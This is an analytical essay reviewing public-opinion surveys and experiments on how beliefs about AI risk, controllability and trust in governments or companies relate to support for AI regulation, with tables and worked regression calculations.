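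In its 2023 AIMS surveys, the institute asked Americans when human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive and whether an AI's creators could be trusted to keep control of it. Pauketat and colleagues have made the AIMS data public, so if the same respondents answered both questions, anyone could calculate the link between the two beliefs for 2023. Asking both questions again would show whether that link has changed.

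## What do these beliefs predict about support for safety regulation?

People who think AI is dangerous want much stricter rules for it than people who don't. People who doubt that humans can control AI also tend to want stricter rules, but people who doubt that governments can enforce rules seem to want them slightly less. Few researchers have tested whether expecting more capable AI changes what rules people want.

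### When nearly everyone agrees

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Ninety-one percent said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

Because 86% of adults support the standards, there is little variation in support for any belief to predict. Suppose half of adults expect humans to lose control of AI. Even if all of them support the standards, 72% of the other half must also support them for the total to reach 86%. The correlation between the belief and support would then be 0.40, the highest possible for any belief held by half of adults.

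Questions about how strict to be leave more room for beliefs to predict the answers. Quinnipiac also asked people which of four options for the pace of AI development came closest to their own view. Of those asked, 30% chose to stop work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. A belief that half of adults hold could have a correlation of up to 0.65 with choosing to stop.

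| What people supported | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| More regulation of AI than now | 75% | YouGov, spring 2026 |
| Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | 73% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
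| Strict regulation because of AI's risks, not minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | Rutgers University, summer 2026 |
| Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |

The 64% for a pause and the 30% for stopping are compatible because the first question let people support several approaches and the second made them pick one. Rutgers also made people choose, and 25% of its respondents preferred minimal regulation, nearly three times the share who opposed the standards Quinnipiac asked about.

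The German telephone survey showed the same contrast. People who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to call the EU's rules too lax, but hardly more likely to want legal requirements. The most useful studies therefore measure support for strict policies that people disagree about.

### What the 2023 AIMS survey measured

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, analyses the supplement to the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 US adults answered questions that the researchers combined into six scores, each from 1 to 7.

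| Score | What the questions covered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing AI | Public campaigns to slow AI, and government regulation that slows it (asked once as support and once as opposition) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it, and on sentient AI | 4.71 |
| Trust in governments | Trust in governments, whether they can enforce AI rules effectively, and whether they have the power to regulate AI | 4.24 |
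| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies, whether AI's creators put safety before profit, and whether they can control every version of an AI | 3.34 |
| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 |
| Perceived risk | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent, Americans or future generations | 4.56 |

Average support for slowing and for bans was slightly above 4, the neutral point, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for both. That leaves much more variation for beliefs to explain than a question with 86% agreement does.

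In Bullock and colleagues' models, age, gender, income, education, race, politics and how often people encountered AI explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding the three trust scores raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and then adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

The table shows how many standard deviations support changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in the belief, comparing people who were alike on everything else in the model.

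| | Slowing, before adding risk | Slowing, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Perceived risk had by far the strongest link to support for slowing AI and for bans. A person whose risk score was 1.6 points higher, a typical spread in the answers, supported slowing AI by about 0.8 points more and bans by nearly one point more. Risk alone explains 36% of the variation in support for slowing and 41% for bans (the squares of its correlations, 0.60 and 0.64). The other variables in the model add only 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

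People who trusted AI companies tended to support bans on AI less, apparently because they saw less danger in it. Among people who saw equal danger, trust in companies had no clear link to support for bans, but it was still linked to less support for slowing AI.

The risk effect may be smaller than it appears. Believing that AI is likely to cause extinction and wanting to ban smarter-than-human AI may be two expressions of one attitude. Agreement with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements also raised the score, so people who tend to agree with survey statements would score high on both. The score for slowing AI included a question on opposing regulation, which partly offsets this tendency, and its link with risk was weaker. This is consistent with the tendency inflating the link between risk and bans, although support for bans may simply depend more on fear.

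Support for regulation could also raise perceived risk, much as Kelley found that wanting a gene technology made Australians trust the scientists behind it. Bullock and colleagues say their data can't show what causes what.

### Why trust in governments changes sign

Trust in governments had a simple correlation of −0.05 with support for slowing AI, so people who trusted governments supported slowing it about as much as everyone else did. In the regression, however, trust in governments had an effect of +0.23. An invented example with 200 people shows how both can be true.

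| Invented group | People | Want to slow AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust governments and companies | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Trust companies only | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Trust governments only | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Trust neither | 80 | 56 | 70% |

Among people who trust companies, those who also trust governments are 20 percentage points more likely to want to slow AI than those who don't. The gap is the same among people who don't trust companies. Overall, though, 58 of the 100 people who trust governments want to slow AI, compared with 62 of the 100 who don't. This is because most people who trust governments also trust companies, and people who trust companies are less likely to want a slowdown.

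The published correlations are enough to repeat the calculation for the real survey. With two predictors, the effect of trust in governments is

b = (r_GS − r_CS × r_GC) / (1 − r_GC²) = (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ +0.21

where G is trust in governments, C is trust in companies, S is support for slowing AI, and each r is the correlation between the two. Including trust in AI as a third predictor gives +0.23, exactly the published figure, so age, income and the other characteristics made almost no difference.

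The positive effect of trust in government comes from comparing people with similar trust in companies and similar trust in AI. A government that won the public's trust would therefore not necessarily find more support for slowing AI. People who trust the government usually trust companies too, so whatever raised trust in government might also raise trust in companies, and support might then stay the same or even fall.

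### The control question inside the score

One question in the AIMS supplement, about whether people trusted that the creators of an AI "can control all current and future versions" of it, comes close to measuring belief that AI is controllable. Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers with those to two questions about companies' trustworthiness, so their results don't show whether the belief about control predicts support for slowing AI on its own. The −0.27 link between trust in companies and that support could come largely from the other two questions.

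The printed average for the control question, 4.84, also appears to be a mistake. The table gives the same average and spread for the question on governments' power to regulate. The three questions in the company score should average 3.34, which is possible only if the control question averaged about 3.41.

A second check supports this. The survey scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so an average of 4.84 would require the share who said yes to exceed the share who said no by 28 percentage points. That is impossible if only 27% trusted creators to keep control, as the Sentience Institute reported. An average of 3.41 would fit that result, with about 27% saying yes, 47% saying no and the rest not sure. The survey's data are public, so the figure could be confirmed and the regression rerun with the control question separate from the others.

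Even then, people could answer "no" for different reasons. The engineer's sceptical colleague might think companies are careless, while the retired teacher might think the task is impossible. Stricter rules for companies would help with carelessness, but if the task is impossible, perhaps only a ban would help.

### Hope matters less than fear

Expecting AI to be beneficial only weakly predicts whether people want it regulated. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults. Respondents rated whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government.

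The researchers also measured four broader outlooks, which they called cultural values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, a general discomfort with new technology. They fitted a model in which cultural values and background influence how much benefit people expect, and all three influence what people support. They then removed the paths from the cultural values to see how much less the model explained.

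| Variation explained in whether AI should be… | Used | Carefully managed | Regulated by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 47% | 24% | 20% |
| Without the paths from cultural values | 46% | 9% | 8% |

Perceived benefit explained support for using AI almost as well without cultural values. For management and regulation, the values provided most of the explanation. Without the paths from perceived benefit, the model still explained 22% of the variation in support for management and 19% for regulation, almost as much as before.

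People who had analytical jobs, earned more or lived in cities expected more benefit from AI for themselves and were also more likely to want it managed and regulated. Older and more conservative people expected less benefit but were also less supportive of government regulation. This may be because enthusiasts want rules for something they expect to be everywhere, while sceptics dislike government about as much as they dislike AI.

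This study also combines a belief about control with other attitudes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured techno-scepticism with four statements, combining "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" with statements about profits, worry and discomfort. They didn't measure perceived risk from AI separately, so their results can't be compared directly with the AIMS regression. The results are also from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had an AI product in mind.

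The team also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology. The students were much more enthusiastic than the public about using AI (by 1.17 points on a five-point scale), but they supported government regulation to the same degree.

### Seven countries and two kinds of trust

A newer and larger survey found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, as were people who knew more about AI.

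This does not necessarily contradict the AIMS result, because the two studies measured different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation in general, and the average answer was 5.28 out of 7. A person can agree with that and still oppose slowing or banning AI. They also measured trust as confidence in the national government overall, whereas two of the three AIMS questions were about governments' ability to regulate AI.

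They also ran an experiment on which rules people prefer. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal had a goal (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). The computer assigned these features at random, so any difference in how often people chose proposals with a certain feature was an effect of that feature.

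Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference was clearest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, but excluding the rest made the preferences slightly stronger.

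In this survey, Americans who did not trust the federal government were about as likely to want AI regulated as those who did. But people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules made by governments over rules made by firms, and people who trusted technology companies had a weaker one. Trust in institutions may therefore matter more for which rules people want, and who they want to make them, than for whether they want rules at all.

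Lundgren and Tallberg measured risk on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Someone who thinks AI will be enormously useful and dangerous would have to choose the middle, so the study can't show what such people want from regulation. Two people with the same forecast of AI's abilities could also choose opposite ends of the scale.

### Stricter rules for more powerful AI

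Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute is unusual because the same people answered questions about how both expert-level and superhuman AI should be developed.

| How it should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total against development under current conditions | 57% | 64% |

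When the AI was more capable, more people wanted nobody ever to build it and fewer were willing to wait for proof. This is the closest evidence in these surveys on how capability affects people's policy preferences. Those who chose to wait for proof accepted, at least in principle, that AI could be shown to be controllable. Some of those who said "never" presumably thought this was impossible for superhuman AI, but others may object to even obedient machines outdoing people.

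The descriptions could also have caused some of the shift. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The benefits listed for superhuman AI also persuaded fewer people. According to Bryson Gillette, an average of 60% called them good reasons to develop it, compared with 68% for expert-level AI, while the average for the risks as reasons not to develop it rose by less than three points. But the two lists of benefits were different, and the only benefit on both, competing with other countries, got 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI.

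The survey's sponsor campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the policy questions came after the questions about risks and benefits. That order may have made people more cautious than they would have been if the policy questions had come first.

Some respondents seem to have agreed with whatever approach they read. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. But slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so at least 52% supported it and at least 4% supported both. Among people who scored lowest on the test of what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet an immediate pause was their second most popular approach.

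Bryson Gillette reports that people who know more about what AI can do are more likely to support stronger regulation. They were also more likely to expect superhuman AI, which suggests that higher expectations and a preference for stricter rules go together. But they most often supported regulation like that for medicines, which requires extensive testing before a product goes on sale, and a pause wasn't among their top three approaches. Their lower support for unrestricted development may be partly due to reading the questions more carefully, which makes it harder to judge whether knowledge of AI's abilities leads people to want stricter rules.

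### Do people who think AI is uncontrollable give up on rules?

The retired teacher, who thinks nobody will be able to switch off advanced AI, could reach opposite conclusions about regulation. She might want governments to ban such systems before anyone builds one, because no rule could restrain it afterward. Or she might think that rules are useless against something so powerful and ignore the subject.

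The evidence, including the German survey, mostly suggests that people who doubt AI can be controlled are more likely to support safety regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI's consequences for society as unpredictable had a stronger preference for rules aimed at safety than those who saw the consequences as predictable. Unpredictable consequences aren't the same as uncontrollable machines, though, and respondents had to choose between two sets of rules, so they couldn't say that neither would work.

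Expecting powerful AI doesn't seem to make people give up on restricting it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 64% wanted it never developed or held back until proven safe and controllable, so at least 31% of adults held both views. Half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, but 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 23% held both of those views.

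These minimums show that many people aren't fatalists, but fatalism could still have an effect. Among those who expected superhuman AI, support for holding it back could have been anywhere from 46% to 96%, compared with 64% overall.

The AIMS data give a better test of another kind of fatalism, the belief that governments can't regulate AI. Two of the three questions in Bullock and colleagues' score for trust in governments were about this belief. The third asked only how much people trust governments, and the researchers also published its results separately. Comparing those with the results for the full score gives a rough idea of how the other two questions behave on their own.

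| Correlation with… | Trusting governments | Thinking governments can regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing AI | −0.28 | about +0.07 |
| Support for bans | −0.20 | about +0.08 |
| Perceived risk | −0.31 | about 0 |

People who trusted governments saw less risk in AI and wanted less done about it. People who thought governments could regulate AI were as worried as everyone else and slightly more supportive of slowing or banning it. Among people who trusted governments equally, the link between believing governments could regulate AI and supporting a slowdown was about +0.18.

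People who doubted that governments could enforce AI rules were no less afraid of AI, but they were a little less likely to want rules, as we would expect if they were fatalistic about government. The effect is small, accounting for perhaps 3% of the differences in support for slowing AI. The causation may also run the other way, if people who want rules convince themselves that rules would work.

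In 2023, more Americans distrusted AI's creators to control it than doubted governments' power to regulate its development. The average and spread of answers imply that about 52% thought governments had this power, 24% thought they didn't, and 24% weren't sure. About 47% didn't trust AI's creators to control it.

Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters polled lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, however, 57% were confident. The Pew and AP-NORC polls showed that many people who doubt the government still want AI regulated. The independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll may reassure people who distrust officials.

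Cultural theory, which sorts people by how they think society should work, includes fatalism, an outlook that would make rules seem pointless. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that the widely used survey questions on individualism and egalitarianism don't measure it. Their study might have missed fatalists, or counted them among the techno-sceptics who agreed that technology has become unmanageable.

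Fatalism about the technology and fatalism about governments should therefore predict different attitudes to regulation. The nurse will probably want strict rules for chatbots on her ward if she thinks inspectors can enforce them, but otherwise she may not bother. The retired teacher may not care much about inspectors, because she wants the systems never to exist. Surveys that combine doubts about companies, governments and machines into one distrust score would fail to distinguish these positions.

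### Changing one belief to see what happens to the others

In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about AI threatening humanity's survival, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.

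ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in reactions would come from the content and not the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

Headlines about threats to survival raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. People who read about extinction became somewhat more worried about it but still worried more about bias and job losses.

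These results suggest that a few headlines can slightly shift beliefs about AI's dangers, but they don't clearly show a change in how powerful people think AI is. For the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" an outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording combined several judgments, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately. A reader could also give a higher rating because she now thinks companies are reckless.

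The second experiment, with 3,000 people, also measured how powerful participants thought AI was and whether they supported AI governance and policies. The main article focuses on whether extinction stories distract from other harms and doesn't report these results. But the data are public and could show whether the same headlines changed both people's beliefs about AI and the rules they wanted.

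Any effect of the headlines on support for rules would probably be small. If answers about AI's capability for catastrophe have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the headlines moved them by about 0.23 standard deviations. If the AIMS figure of 0.49 were a true causal effect of perceived risk and applied here, support for slowing AI would rise by about 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The second experiment had about 750 people in each group, barely enough to detect a change of that size.

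Longer exposure to an argument may change views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the views of 89 people changed during an evening event at Harvard University in March 2026, which included a talk, a conversation and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the share who called reducing the risk a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%.

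The small change in priorities looks like another ceiling effect. Nearly everyone agreed before the talk, so even a 20-point rise in expected risk couldn't produce many new supporters. It would have been better to test whether the audience came to want stricter measures, such as a ban on testing instead of a treaty.

Respondents to the Harvard survey estimated the risk from "unimpeded AI development". Someone who answers 70% may not be pessimistic about the future, because she may think regulation would greatly reduce the risk. A poll that asked for the chance of extinction without that condition would group her with people who think nothing can help. Including the condition makes it more likely that people who report higher risk also support regulation.

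Among people at the event who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a similar result for experts from a shorter test, in which reading passages had no statistically significant effect on their opinions.

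Experiments on jobs come closer to testing capability. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which messages about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Such messages imply that AI can do those workers' jobs, so they raise expectations of its abilities. But they also describe a harm, and people may want regulation to protect their income without having any view on whether humans can control AI.

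Neither these messages nor the earlier experiment on autonomous and sentient AI changed only beliefs about capability. To do that, a message would have to describe AI as more skilled without making it sound more threatening or wilful. For example, researchers could tell one group that AI systems now solve famous mathematical problems, tell another that engineers had shown they could reliably shut such systems down, and ask both groups whether they support testing, slowdowns and bans. The AIMS regression suggests that the first message would change support for regulation mainly among people who found it frightening. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results suggest that people who found it exciting would want about as much regulation as before.
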